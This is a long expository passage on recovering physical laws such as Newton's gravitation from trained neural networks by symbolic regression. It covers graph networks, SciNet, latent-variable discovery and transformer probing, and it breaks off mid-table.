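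The search isn't guaranteed to find the best formula. Ten symbols can already form 10²⁰ strings of length 20, which is too many to check. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proved that no fast method is likely to work in every case. The proof turns a known hard problem into a search for a formula. Suppose you want to know whether coins worth 6, 10 and 15 can add up to exactly 29. Give a symbolic regression program one data point, with x₁ = 6, x₂ = 10, x₃ = 15 and y = 29, and allow it only addition. Every formula it can build is a sum of coins, so a formula with zero error exists only if the coins can make 29, which they can't. A program that always found the best formula quickly would therefore solve every coin problem quickly, however many coins there were and however large their values. Nobody knows a method that does this, and most computer scientists believe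 that none exists. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) argues that this proof has a limitation and reaches the same conclusion in a different way.

The proof concerns the worst case, and laws of physics may well be easier to find than the answers to artificial coin problems. Still, the proof means that a failed search is weak evidence that no formula exists, unless the same search succeeds on a comparable problem with a known answer. For Vafa's group, the oracle served as that control.

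### A network shaped like a force calculation

A graph network contains two smaller networks, which are usually called the edge function and the node function. To predict how body i will accelerate, it first applies the edge function φₑ to body i and each other body j. The result is a list of numbers called a message:

eᵢⱼ = φₑ(body i, body j)

It then adds up the messages that body i receives, number by number, and passes the total to the node function φᵥ:

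aᵢ = φᵥ(body i, Σⱼ eᵢⱼ)

The network uses the same two functions for every body and every pair. Newton's calculation has the same structure. It finds the force from each other body, adds the forces, and divides by the mass. But training only compares the predicted accelerations with the correct ones, so the messages don't have to be forces. They could in principle be any numbers from which the node function can calculate the acceleration.

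Cranmer's groups found a simple argument that, under certain conditions, the messages must be forces in disguise. Consider one receiving body and ignore its mass for the moment, so that the network's output is the net force. Assume that the network predicts perfectly for any number of other bodies. With one other body, the output has to be that body's force:

φᵥ(e₁) = f₁

With two other bodies, the output has to be the sum of the two forces:

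φᵥ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φᵥ(e₁) + φᵥ(e₂)

So applying φᵥ to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each message and then adding. A continuous function with this property must be linear, which means that it multiplies the message by some matrix B. If the message has as many numbers as the force has components, and forces can point in any direction, B must also be invertible. Then

e = B⁻¹f

and each number in the message is a fixed weighted sum of the force's components.

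To see this with numbers, put a second body at a displacement of (3, 4) from the first and let Gm₁m₂ = 50. The distance is 5, so the force has size 50/25 = 2. It points along (3/5, 4/5), which gives a force of (1.2, 1.6). Suppose the network has settled on the map

[[2, 0], [1, 1]]

which doubles the first component and replaces the second with the sum of the two. The message is then (2.4, 2.8). Now add a third body that pulls with a force of (0, −1), for which the message is also (0, −1). The messages add up to (2.4, 1.8). The node function halves the first number to get 1.2, and subtracts that from the second to get 0.6. This is correct, because the net force is (1.2 + 0, 1.6 − 1) = (1.2, 0.6).

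A nonlinear map would fail. If the message contained the square of the second component, the two bodies would contribute 2.56 and 1, totaling 3.56. The total would be the same if the third body pulled with +1 instead of −1, although the net force would then be 2.6 instead of 0.6. Once the squares have been added, the node function cannot distinguish the two cases.

The argument allows the messages to vary in some ways. If every training example has the same number of bodies, each message can include a fixed constant, because the node function can subtract the total. The matrix can also differ from one receiving body to another. If messages have many more numbers than the force has components, the argument fails. The edge function could copy the properties of each sending body into a different part of the message, and the node function could then compute the forces. Cranmer and colleagues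 call this cheating. To test for it, they trained networks on three-dimensional systems of four or six bodies, then ran them on larger systems. The errors grew sharply in networks whose messages had more than three numbers, and less in networks whose messages had two or three.

### Why it helps to split the problem

A trained graph network gives the inputs and outputs of its edge and node functions separately, so symbolic regression can search for one function and then the other. With N candidates for each, that means trying 2N formulas, while searching for both together would mean trying N² combinations. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* uses the example of a billion candidates for each function, which gives 10¹⁸ combinations. At a million formulas a second, the combined search would take over 30,000 years, while the two separate searches would take about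 half an hour.

The split also reduces the number of variables, because a formula for the message involves only two bodies, however many the system has. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) applies this to quantities that vary over space, where the program handles only two neighbouring points at a time.

The 2020 researchers also tried the search without a network. They gave the program the properties of all six bodies in a system governed by an inverse-square force, and asked for a formula for the acceleration of body 2 along the x-axis. The formula it returned contained the y-coordinate of body 4, the x-coordinates of bodies 1 and 6, and several large constants. It left out all the masses and even the position of body 2.

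A network can sometimes reveal how a problem divides when nobody knows this in advance. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) fits a network whose derivatives have exact formulas, and uses them to detect where the function separates. For example, if f(x, y) is a sum g(x) + h(y), then ∂²f/∂x∂y is zero everywhere, and the program can search for g and h separately. AI Feynman used a network for a similar purpose. Neither method needs the network to have an internal part that computes forces.

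### Which force laws came out

The 2019 work recovered a force that weakens as 1/r from simulated bodies. The 2020 paper, by Cranmer and six others, turned the approach into a general method and tested it on six force laws. For each law, the researchers simulated systems of four or eight bodies in two and three dimensions, and trained graph networks to predict the accelerations. They compared four kinds of message. The first had 100 numbers and no restrictions. The second had only as many numbers as the simulation had dimensions. The third had 100 numbers, but training penalized the size of each one, which pushed unnecessary numbers towards zero (an L1 penalty). The fourth was partly random, and training penalized differences between the messages and pure noise (a KL penalty).

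The table shows where symbolic regression recovered the law. The results were the same in two and three dimensions.

| Force law | 100 numbers, unrestricted | 2 or 3 numbers | 100 numbers, L1 penalty | 100 numbers, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r attraction | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/r² attraction | no | yes | yes | no |
| Springs | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Electric charges | no | yes | no | no |

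Prediction accuracy did not show which networks would yield a law. For the inverse-square force in two dimensions, the unrestricted network and the network limited to two-number messages had the same prediction error, 1.6 in the simulation's units. But a linear combination of the true force components explained 99.3% of the variation in the two-number messages and only 0.4% in the unrestricted network's messages.

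The list of candidates for the two-number network shows how a formula is chosen. The formulas describe one of the two numbers in the message, where m₂ is the mass of the sending body and Δx and Δy are the components of the displacement. The r³ is correct for an inverse-square force because its y component is 1/r² multiplied by Δy/r. The scores are calculated from the paper's error figures.

| Formula | Length | Average error | Score |
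|---|---|---|---|
| −184Δy / r² | 8 | 914 | 0.25 |
| −142m₂Δy / r³ | 12 | 160 | 0.44 |
| (2.78 − 152m₂Δy) / r³ | 14 | 131 | 0.10 |
| (31.6Δx − 152m₂Δy) / r³ | 16 | 69 | 0.32 |
| (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154m₂Δy) / r³ | 18 | 42 | 0.25 |
| (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy) / r³ | 20 | 18.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy) / r³ | 22 | 18.0 | 0.01 |

The formula of length 12 has the best score by a narrow margin. It has the right dependence on mass and distance, but it omits the Δx term that the formula of length 20 includes, and its error is almost nine times that of the longer formula. A physicist would learn the inverse-square law from either one. The score is only a reasonable preference for short formulas, so the whole list is worth reading. For the 1/r force, the same rule selects a formula with both terms, (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r².

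Energies can be added just as forces can, so the researchers could also recover the law for charges from energy. They trained a version of the network in which each pair of bodies contributes a single number to the system's total energy, and calculated the motion from how that total changes with position and momentum. Symbolic regression then found a term proportional to q₁q₂/r, the correct form for the potential energy of two charges.

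Tan and colleagues repeated the force experiments with four bodies in two dimensions. They also added a new kind of network, which starts with 100 numbers per message and gradually loses the ones that vary least. They graded the two numbers in each message separately, for charges, springs, 1/r and 1/r². The two-number network and the pruned network gave the correct form in all eight cases, although some formulas lacked the Δx or Δy term or contained a small spurious constant. For springs with a natural length of 1, for example, one formula from the two-number network was

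(1/r − 0.9995)(0.886Δy + 1.856Δx) + 0.032

The true force is proportional to (1/r − 1) times the displacement. The search took about ten minutes on a laptop chip. The paper presents pruning as a way to avoid needing to know the number of dimensions in advance, but in these experiments the pruning stopped at two numbers, the correct number, so they don't show that it would find the right number unaided.

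The other networks were less dependable. The L1 penalty succeeded in six of the eight cases, and the KL penalty and the unrestricted network succeeded in four each. In 2020, the unrestricted network had never succeeded, and the KL penalty had worked for 1/r but failed for 1/r², the reverse of the new result. Success with these networks seems to depend on details of the training or on luck, whereas short messages worked for all four laws both times.

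The mass of the receiving body is missing from the 1/r and 1/r² formulas because the edge function can compute acceleration instead of force. The force on body 1 is proportional to m₁m₂, so dividing it by m₁ to get the acceleration cancels m₁. The edge function can also compute the force and leave this division to the node function. The predictions are the same either way, so training does not favor the force.

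### Thirty years of the solar system

In simulations, the researchers gave the network the known masses. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, by Pablo Lemos and four colleagues, describes an attempt to find the masses and the law together. The group took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA's Horizons service. The data ran from 1980 to 2013 in 30-minute steps. The group trained the network on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and tested it on the last three.

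The data were closer to a simulation than the paper suggests. They came from Horizons, an ephemeris, which is a table of calculated positions. Its makers fit a gravitational model to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements, then compute the orbits from that model, so the positions already follow Newton's law with small corrections. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the method can handle real masses and distances, but a weaker test of whether it can handle real measurement errors.

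The group replaced the node function with Newton's second law. Each body had one adjustable number, and the network divided the body's summed messages by it to get the acceleration. The group also built in the third law: the network computed one force for each pair, and gave the second body the same force with the opposite sign. This removes the ambiguity about the receiving body's mass. If two bodies accelerate each other by a₁ and a₂, the third law requires

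m₁a₁ = m₂a₂

so the ratio of the accelerations gives the ratio of the masses. With the Sun's number fixed at 1, training can determine all the others.

After training, the mean squared relative error in the accelerations was about 0.2%, or a typical error of roughly 4%. The predicted orbits drifted away from the true ones after several months. The inferred masses were off by 9.1% on average. The worst estimates were for bodies that barely affect anything else, such as Mercury, Venus and Saturn's small moon Phoebe, because a light body's mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies.

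The group then ran PySR on 500 samples of the edge function's inputs and outputs. It tested over a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best score was

F = −G M₁M₂ r⃗ / r³

which is Newton's law, with r⃗ as the displacement and a value of G very close to the true one. When the group put this formula in place of the edge function and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell to 1.6%. Orbits calculated with the formula and the new masses were as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses.

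### Ten measurements and a known equation

Tan and colleagues also extracted formulas from networks that had seen only ten data points. Ten points are normally far too few, but these were physics-informed neural networks, which have the governing equation in their training error. For a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring in oil, the equation was

d²x/dt² + 4 dx/dt + 400x = 0

During training, the computer calculated the left-hand side for the network's output at 30 moments between t = 0 and t = 1, and penalised the network whenever the result differed from zero. The ten measurements covered only the first third of this interval, slightly more than one swing. The physics-informed network could continue the oscillation, while an ordinary network with the same layers and the same ten points predicted much worse.

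The researchers then took 5,000 points from each trained network and searched for a formula.

| System | True solution | Extracted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading in one dimension | e^(−1.974t) sin(3.142x) | e^(−1.981t) sin(3.144x) |
| Travelling wave equation | sin(3.142x) cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | 1.005 e^(−2t) cos(19.90t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) cos(19.625t) |

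For heat and waves, the agreement is excellent. The networks had to estimate the rate of heat flow and the wave speed, and the formulas gave slightly better values than the networks did (0.201 against 0.196 for heat, where the true value is 0.200). The paper describes all three solutions as exact, but the one for the oscillator is only approximate. Its formula has no phase, which a lower frequency partly offsets. As a result, the weight starts with a velocity of −2 instead of at rest, and the formula satisfies an equation with 389 in place of 400.

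These formulas also differ from a force law. The researchers supplied the law and recovered its solution for one starting condition, which is like giving the network Newton's law and recovering one planet's path. This can be useful when an equation is known but hard to solve. The network turns ten points into thousands that fit the equation, so the search is much less likely to settle on a wrong formula.

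### Putting the formula back

A formula may match a component's recorded outputs closely and still miss something the network needs. The direct test is to replace the component with the formula and run the whole network on new data. If the predictions are as good as before, the formula has captured what mattered for the task. Tan's software does this automatically. It can also continue training the rest of the network with the formula in place, which improves the predictions but spoils the test, because the other parts may learn to compensate for the formula's mistakes. The comparison should therefore come before any retraining.

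Adjusting the formula's constants is easier to justify, because it can reduce the errors that build up when the network approximates the data and the formula approximates the network. The 2020 researchers kept the form of each formula and refitted its constants to the original data.

A harder test uses inputs outside the training range. Many networks, including those of 2020, use activation functions that make them piecewise linear, so they continue in straight lines far from the training data. Suppose such a network has learned the attractive force 1/r² for distances from 1 to 10 and continues along the tangent beyond that. At r = 10 the force is 0.01 and falls by 0.002 per unit of distance. The network's force would reach zero at r = 15 and become repulsive beyond it, while the formula 1/r² remains correct at any distance.

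*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* uses a dark matter simulation to compare a trained network with a formula extracted from it. The researchers withheld the densest fifth of the data and trained the network on the rest. On the training data, the network's average error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the withheld data, the network's error more than doubled, to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089.

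### Faithful to the network or true of the world

A formula that predicts better than the network it came from can't be an exact description of that network. In the solar-system experiment, Newton's formula predicted the orbits better than the network did, even before the group improved its estimates of the masses. The network's forces were typically wrong by a few per cent, in ways that had no short description. Because the search favours short formulas, it left out these errors and returned the simple law that the network approximated. This formula matched the network less closely than a longer one could have, but it described the real forces more accurately.

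Leaving out the network's mistakes is convenient for a physicist who wants the law of gravity, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know how the network will behave. If a spacecraft used the trained network and an engineer calculated its path with Newton's formula, the engineer would get the path wrong.

In an opposite case, Tan and colleagues had a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, multiply three-digit numbers and ran symbolic regression on its answers. The correct formula, x₀x₁, was among the candidates, but the rule selected x₀x₁ plus the term x₁/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀). This formula is wrong as arithmetic but matched the model's answers better. The added term may describe a systematic error in the model or merely fit some scattered mistakes, and only testing it on new multiplications could settle which.

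Researchers need to check separately whether a formula is faithful to the network and whether it is true. They can test faithfulness by comparing the formula with the network on new inputs, including unusual ones, and truth by comparing the formula with new measurements.

### What was left to discover

The researchers built many assumptions about mechanics into the network, so one could object that they found Newton's mechanics there because they had put it there. A graph network is built so that bodies act in pairs and their effects add up. Lemos's group also supplied Newton's second and third laws of motion, made the forces depend only on relative positions, and used logarithms of distance to make the learning easier. The group acknowledges that the discovery was possible only because of such assumptions.

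The network's design leaves the force law open: how the force varies with distance and with each mass, whether it attracts or repels, and in which direction it points. The 2020 experiments show this, because the same kind of network yielded several different laws. One simulated force was zero at distances below 2 and then switched on, and the extracted formula had the switch at r > 2. Lemos's network also had to find 30 masses relative to the Sun's, the smallest about a trillion times lighter than the Sun. Newton, too, had his laws of motion before he used them to argue for universal gravitation.

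Besides gravity, the assumptions also suit heat flow between the cells of a grid, where each neighbour contributes a flow and the flows add up. In *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a graph network trained on pairs of cells yielded the exact rule that engineers use to update the temperature of each cell.

The objection is stronger for a system that nobody understands, because forces in it may not act in pairs. In a molecule, for example, some forces depend on the angle between three atoms. A graph network with short messages could not represent these forces properly and would predict badly, so the researcher would at least see that something was wrong. A network with long messages might predict well by passing along the positions of all the atoms, and a search for a pairwise law would then find nothing or, worse, a misleading formula. Researchers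 can guard against this by training networks with messages of different lengths and comparing their errors, including on systems with more bodies than the training examples had. If two or three numbers per message predict as well as a hundred, that supports the assumption that forces act in pairs and add up.

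## In which variables should an extracted law be written?

The messages in a well-trained graph network are weighted sums of the force's components, which is why the extracted formulas contained odd mixtures of Δx and Δy. Any latent variable can be mixed in the same way, because a later layer can usually undo an earlier layer's mixing. A network that has learned a law therefore rarely stores textbook quantities, and a formula written in the network's variables may look nothing like the law physicists know.

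### One oscillator, four descriptions

Take a mass on a spring, in units that make both the mass and the stiffness equal to 1. If x is its position, v its velocity and a prime means a rate of change, then

x′ = v

v′ = −x

The quantity x² + v², which is twice the energy, stays constant. Now suppose a network stores u = x + v and w = v instead. This loses no information, because x = u − w. Differentiating and substituting gives

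u′ = x′ + v′ = v − x = w − (u − w) = 2w − u

w′ = v′ = −x = w − u

and the conserved quantity becomes (u − w)² + w².

A perfect search for formulas in this network would return u′ = 2w − u and w′ = w − u. They would be faithful to the network and true of the world, but few people would recognise a spring. Differentiating the first equation again makes it visible:

u″ = 2w′ − u′ = 2(w − u) − (2w − u) = −u

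So u oscillates just as x does, and equals √2 times the position the mass will have an eighth of a period later.

The table adds two other ways to describe the same motion.

| Variables | Equations | Constant quantity | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and v | x′ = v, v′ = −x | x² + v² | x |
| u = x + v and w = v | u′ = 2w − u, w′ = w − u | (u − w)² + w² | u − w |
| q = x³ and v | q′ = 3q^(2/3) v, v′ = −q^(1/3) | q^(2/3) + v² | q^(1/3) |
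| amplitude A and phase φ | A′ = 0, φ′ = 1 | A | A cos φ |

Amplitude and phase have the simplest equations, but calculating the position from them requires a cosine, so the complexity has moved from the law to the translation between variables and measurements. Every description has two variables, a quantity that stays constant, and motion that repeats after a time of 2π. A physicist can look for features like these without knowing what the variables mean.

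### SciNet and the angles of the planets

One way to find out which variables a network needs is to make it pass information about its observations through a narrow layer. *Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020) does this with a network called SciNet. An encoder compresses the observations into a few latent variables, and a decoder takes those variables and a question and outputs an answer. For a particle moving at constant speed, the observations might be its first few seconds of motion, and the question might be where it will be at some later time. The decoder never receives the observations, so the latent variables must contain everything it needs to know about the particle's motion, in this case a starting position and a speed.

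Training also favored using as few latent variables as possible and making them statistically independent. On a damped pendulum, SciNet stored the frequency in one variable and the damping factor in another, and left the spare ones at zero. In tests of different layer widths on simulated quantum measurements, the error stopped falling at two variables for a single qubit (the simplest quantum system) and at six for a pair, the numbers that quantum theory requires.

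The network separated frequency from damping partly because of its training data. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that the textbook variables emerged under the assumption of uncorrelated sampling. If slow pendulums had also tended to be heavily damped, the pressure for independence would have favoured some mixture of frequency and damping.

Their best-known example concerns Mars, which sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky. They simulated 3,665 weekly observations from within Copernicus's lifetime, each giving the directions of the Sun and Mars from the Earth, and trained SciNet to predict later directions. They allowed the network to change each latent variable only by adding a fixed number to it from one week to the next.

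The direction of Mars from the Earth can't change steadily, because it sometimes reverses. But in the simulation, where the orbits were circular, the Earth advanced by 6.9° a week as seen from the Sun, and Mars by 3.7°. SciNet's two variables were linear combinations of these two angles. SciNet didn't need to separate the angles, because their sum and difference also advanced steadily, by 10.6° and 3.2° a week.

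Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, removed the restriction and let a network learn any differential equation for its latent variables. The network again learned linear combinations of the two angles that change at constant rates. They chose two variables because the error was much lower with two than with one, and only slightly lower still with three or four.

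The SciNet paper describes the result as a switch to a heliocentric representation, which slightly overstates it. The line from the Earth to Mars is the sum of two arrows, one from the Earth to the Sun and one from the Sun to Mars, and each turns at a steady rate. Adding the arrows in the opposite order gives the old Earth-centred model, in which Mars moves on a small circle whose centre moves around the Earth on a larger one. The arrows' angles are the same in both models, so the latent variables can't show which model is right. One advantage of putting the Sun in the centre is that the Earth's orbit alone accounts for the small circles of all the outer planets, but SciNet's data included only Mars.

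### Counting variables in a video

SciNet's inputs were already angles and positions. Chen, Huang and colleagues started from videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame, in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021; journal version 2022, titled *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*). Each frame contained 49,152 numbers, although two are enough to describe the state of a swinging pendulum. A single frame still doesn't fully describe that state, because it doesn't show which way the pendulum is moving.

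The method has three steps:

1. Train a network to predict the next two frames from the current two, passing the information through a layer of 64 or 8,192 numbers.
2. Estimate how many of those numbers can vary independently. Each pair of frames gives one point in the space of the layer's activations, and the program measures how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. If the points lie along a curve, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. If they fill a surface, it quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵈ.
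3. Train a second network to compress the layer into exactly that many variables and reconstruct it from them.

For a double pendulum, which has two angles and two angular velocities, the estimated number of variables was 4.7, according to Cosmos. Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, in this case four, because positions and velocities come in pairs. Ordinary rounding would have given five. The even-number rule relies on knowledge of mechanics, although the paper says the method needs no prior knowledge of the underlying physics. For a flame, nobody knows the correct number or whether it should be even.

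To check whether the variables contained the familiar quantities, the researchers trained another small network to translate them. It recovered the angle of a single pendulum to within about 6° and its angular velocity to within about 43° per second. For the double pendulum, the errors were about 10° in the angles and 90° to 130° per second in the velocities. The variables held much of the right information, but the translation was a neural network and did not provide a formula. Chen and colleagues left the translation into human physics to future work. ScienceAlert reported that Hod Lipson, who led the group, said the number of variables was the same each time the program restarted but the variables themselves were different. This is likely because a system can have many equally good sets of variables, as the oscillator does.

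Having the right number of variables doesn't guarantee a complete description. A pendulum's kinetic and potential energy don't determine which side of its lowest point it is on or which direction it is moving, so they don't determine what it will do next. They therefore aren't state variables, although Chen and colleagues suggest that they could replace the angle and angular velocity.

The unnamed variables were still useful for prediction. When the network used its own predictions as input, images of the double pendulum that passed only through the larger layers soon blurred or vanished. Passing them through the four variables kept the pendulum recognisable for much longer, although each step was less accurate.

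### The Lorenz equations in disguise

Tan and colleagues went a step further and extracted equations from a network that had to find its own variables. Their test case was a simplified model of convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made famous:

x′ = 10(y − x)

y′ = x(28 − z) − y

z′ = xy − 2.7z

The system is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting point soon lead to very different paths, but every path settles onto the same two-lobed shape, called an attractor. The researchers made ten numbers from random weighted sums of the three variables and gave a network only these. The network compressed them linearly into three latent variables, used a small inner network to calculate how fast these change, and converted the result back into ten numbers.

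Symbolic regression on the inner network gave three equations. With h₀, h₁ and h₂ as the latent variables, the first was

h₀′ = (11.59 − 0.14h₂)(h₂ − h₀) + (0.82h₁ + 4.16)(0.50h₂ + 0.61h₀ + h₁ + 7.09) − 34.48

This looks nothing like any of Lorenz's equations, yet the path traced by the three formulas had the two lobes once it was converted back to Lorenz's variables. The network predicted better than the formulas on the training trajectory, but the formulas had much smaller errors on 200 trajectories with new starting points.

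Mixed variables account for many of the extra terms. The right-hand sides of Lorenz's equations contain seven terms, each with one variable or a product of two. After a linear change of variables, each equation can contain up to ten terms: a constant, three single variables and six products. But the second and third extracted equations also contain products of three variables, with small coefficients. No linear change of variables can produce these from Lorenz's equations, so they must be errors of the network or the search. Tan and colleagues also attribute the differences partly to the network's failure to learn the dynamics exactly. Such errors can have little effect on the attractor, which is almost a surface, because equations that differ elsewhere can nearly agree there.

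Nothing in the training favoured variables with simple equations. It included a penalty that the paper calls a sparsity term, but this only kept the latent variables and their rates of change small, which doesn't reduce the number of terms in the equations. An older method, the SINDy autoencoder, finds the variables and the equations together. It builds each equation from a fixed list of possible terms and favours equations with few terms, so it also favours variables that have such equations. But the researcher has to put the right terms on the list.

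### Recovering a quantity from its gradient

Sometimes a network computes a familiar quantity in a distorted form, such as x³ instead of x. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients*, gives a way to remove the distortion. Write the network's output as

F = φ(g)

where g is a readable quantity that depends on the inputs, and φ is an unknown function that never takes the same value twice. The gradient of F, written ∇F, lists how fast F changes with each input. By the chain rule,

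∇F = φ′(g) ∇g

Since φ′(g) is a single number, it changes the length of the gradient but leaves it parallel to ∇g. For example, if g = x² + v², its gradient at x = 3 and v = 4 is (6, 8). If the network computes g³ instead, its gradient there is 3 × 25² = 1,875 times as long, or (11,250, 15,000). Dividing either gradient by its length gives (0.6, 0.8).

Wetzel calculates the network's gradients at thousands of points, scales each to length 1, and uses symbolic regression to find a formula whose scaled gradients match. With two inputs, this amounts to comparing a ratio of derivatives, as Schmidt and Lipson did in their search for conserved quantities.

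The method was designed for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into two classes. A classifier only needs to determine whether g is above some threshold, so it can distort g freely. Wetzel trained classifiers on six artificial problems and counts four of the extracted formulas, including x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃), as exact in form and the other two as approximations.

One of the approximations has a bearing on gravity. The boundary between the two classes was

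x₁x₂ / [(x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²] = 1

which has the form of Newton's law, with x₁ and x₂ as the masses and the bracket as the squared distance. The search returned

x₁x₂ − [(x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²]

Wetzel thinks the algorithm probably replaced the division with an approximation. A simpler explanation is that both formulas sort every point the same way, since m₁m₂/r² is greater than 1 exactly when m₁m₂ − r² is greater than 0. The labels therefore gave no reason to prefer the division. Wetzel leaves open why a classifier should represent the right quantity far from the boundary, and this one probably didn't. Someone looking for a force law should train the network on measured forces, since labels for strong and weak forces don't determine the law.

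The method discards φ and the numerical scale of the output, but φ is a function of one variable, so it is easy to fit afterwards. The method also doesn't separate mixed variables. If a neuron computes (x + v)³, the method will return x + v. This correctly describes what the neuron computes, but the physicist still has to work out that x and v would be a better pair of variables.

### Newton, Lagrange and Hamilton

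Even after choosing position and velocity, we can write the law in several ways. In Newton's version, the force on the spring's mass is −x and the acceleration equals the force. Joseph-Louis Lagrange and William Rowan Hamilton each found a way to derive the motion from a single function of the kinetic energy T = ½v² and the potential energy V = ½x².

- In Lagrange's version, the function is L = T − V and the rule is d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x. The left side is v′ and the right side is −x.
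- In Hamilton's version, the function is H = T + V, written with the momentum p instead of the velocity. The rules are x′ = ∂H/∂p and p′ = −∂H/∂x, which give x′ = p and p′ = −x.

Newton's, Lagrange's and Hamilton's versions of the spring's law all predict the same motion, so no measurement of the spring can distinguish them, and people choose by convenience. Friction is easy to add to Newton's version. Lagrange's works directly in awkward coordinates, such as the angles of a double pendulum. Hamilton's shows the conserved energy, but it needs the momentum, which can be a complicated function of the coordinates and velocities.

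### What makes one description better?

The obvious criterion is sparsity, meaning as few terms as possible. The equations for x and v have two terms, and those for u and w have four. But sparsity would also favour amplitude and phase over position and velocity. And it can't choose between x and v and any rotated pair

a = x cos θ + v sin θ, b = v cos θ − x sin θ

because these satisfy a′ = b and b′ = −a for every angle θ. The law of the spring alone doesn't reveal which variable is the position.

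A small change to the system helps to decide. Add friction proportional to the velocity, with strength c:

| Variables | Equations with friction |
|---|---|
| x and v | x′ = v, v′ = −x − cv |
| u and w | u′ = (2 − c)w − u, w′ = (1 − c)w − u |
| A and φ | A′ = −cA sin² φ, φ′ = 1 − c sin φ cos φ |

When the law is written in position and velocity, friction adds one term to one equation. In the other descriptions, friction changes both equations, and the pair that was simplest without it becomes the most complicated. This is a good reason to prefer the textbook variables, which keep different influences separate and so let a person reuse most of the law when the circumstances change. A researcher with data from only one system may therefore not be able to tell which variables are best.

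Symmetry helps too. Space has no preferred direction, so a force between two simple bodies should point along the line joining them. If a graph network yields two formulas that mix Δx and Δy in different proportions, a researcher can look for the matrix that turns them into the components of a vector along that line. This removes the mixing without requiring the researcher to know how the force varies with distance.

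Wetzel suggests using units to reject candidate formulas. For instance, x + v is invalid because it adds metres to metres per second. But constants can have units, as G does in Newton's law of gravitation, so x + (1 second) × v is valid. Units therefore rule out very little unless the researcher also limits which constants may have units.

### Do independently trained networks agree?

If separately trained networks always arrived at the same description, that might be a reason to take it seriously. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) tested whether they do, using networks that could express many different theories. For each physical system, a network learned a function S of position x and velocity v. A final layer, shared by all the systems, then predicted the acceleration as a weighted sum of 172 terms built from x, v and the derivatives of S. The possible sums include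 both Lagrange's and Hamilton's rules.

One network used about 42 terms for a plain oscillator, where the single term −x would have been enough. The second derivatives of a quadratic function are constants, so many of the terms were just multiples of x. Those terms no longer coincided when a pendulum, gravity and a relativistic oscillator were added to the training, so the network had to use a more selective set of terms. In one case, the number of important terms for the oscillator fell from 20 to 6.

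The researchers then trained 50 networks on each system, identical except for their random starting parameters. They reduced each network's final-layer activations to the one combination that varied most, and found that it was strongly correlated across networks. They conclude that two AI scientists agree. But they note in the appendix that for the simpler systems this combination corresponds mainly to the true acceleration. Any networks that predict the acceleration accurately will show that correlation, even if they have learned different theories.

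A more informative test compared S with a weighted sum of kinetic and potential energies. Fu and colleagues classed a network as Hamiltonian if the two weights had the same sign, and Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. After training on the oscillator and the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks were Hamiltonian, but most became Lagrangian with harder systems. For a double pendulum, Lagrange's formula matched the networks' internal terms with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for Hamilton's.

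The paper sums up this result as "the Lagrangian is all you need", but it also notes that the choice of coordinates made the outcome unsurprising. The inputs were velocities instead of momenta, and Hamilton's rule doesn't work with velocities in the harder systems. This doesn't explain why the change began with gravity, because in the paper's one-dimensional version of gravity the velocity equals the momentum, so the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian rules are both exact.

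The networks in these comparisons also shared a design, so their agreement could reflect the design as much as the physics. The Stanford group's transformers, for example, learned mainly the force or mainly the ellipse, depending on how many past positions they could use.

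## What can be found inside networks that have no part set aside for forces?

In a graph network, the messages are the obvious place to look for a force, but a transformer has no equivalent. None of its activations is trained to play a particular role, so researchers have to find the relevant quantities before they can look for a formula that connects them. They have come close to identifying the whole calculation in a few small networks. In large models of fluids, they have mostly found individual quantities, and it is often unclear how the model uses them.

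### Four tests on an oscillator

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers to predict the motion of a mass on a spring. Each network received a series of positions x and velocities v at equal intervals Δt, and had to predict the next pair. The frequency ω and the interval varied from one series to the next, so the network had to infer both from the data.

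Without friction, the exact rule for one step is

x_next = x cos ωΔt + (v/ω) sin ωΔt

v_next = v cos ωΔt − ωx sin ωΔt

The four coefficients of x and v form a table called the matrix exponential. A network that uses this method must calculate them from the earlier part of the series and apply them to the latest position and velocity. The researchers compared this method with two standard approximations, the Taylor expansion and the linear multistep method, which calculate different intermediate quantities and work well only when Δt is small.

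They set four tests for whether a network uses a method:

1. A linear probe can read the method's intermediate quantities from the activations.
2. The networks that predict better hold these quantities more clearly.
3. The quantities account for most of the variation in some layer's activations.
4. When researchers replace the activations with ones calculated from the quantities alone, the network still predicts well. If they use a different Δt in that calculation, the predictions change accordingly.

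The fourth test gives the strongest evidence. It is the kind of intervention that was missing from the Stanford study of planetary transformers.

| Test | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
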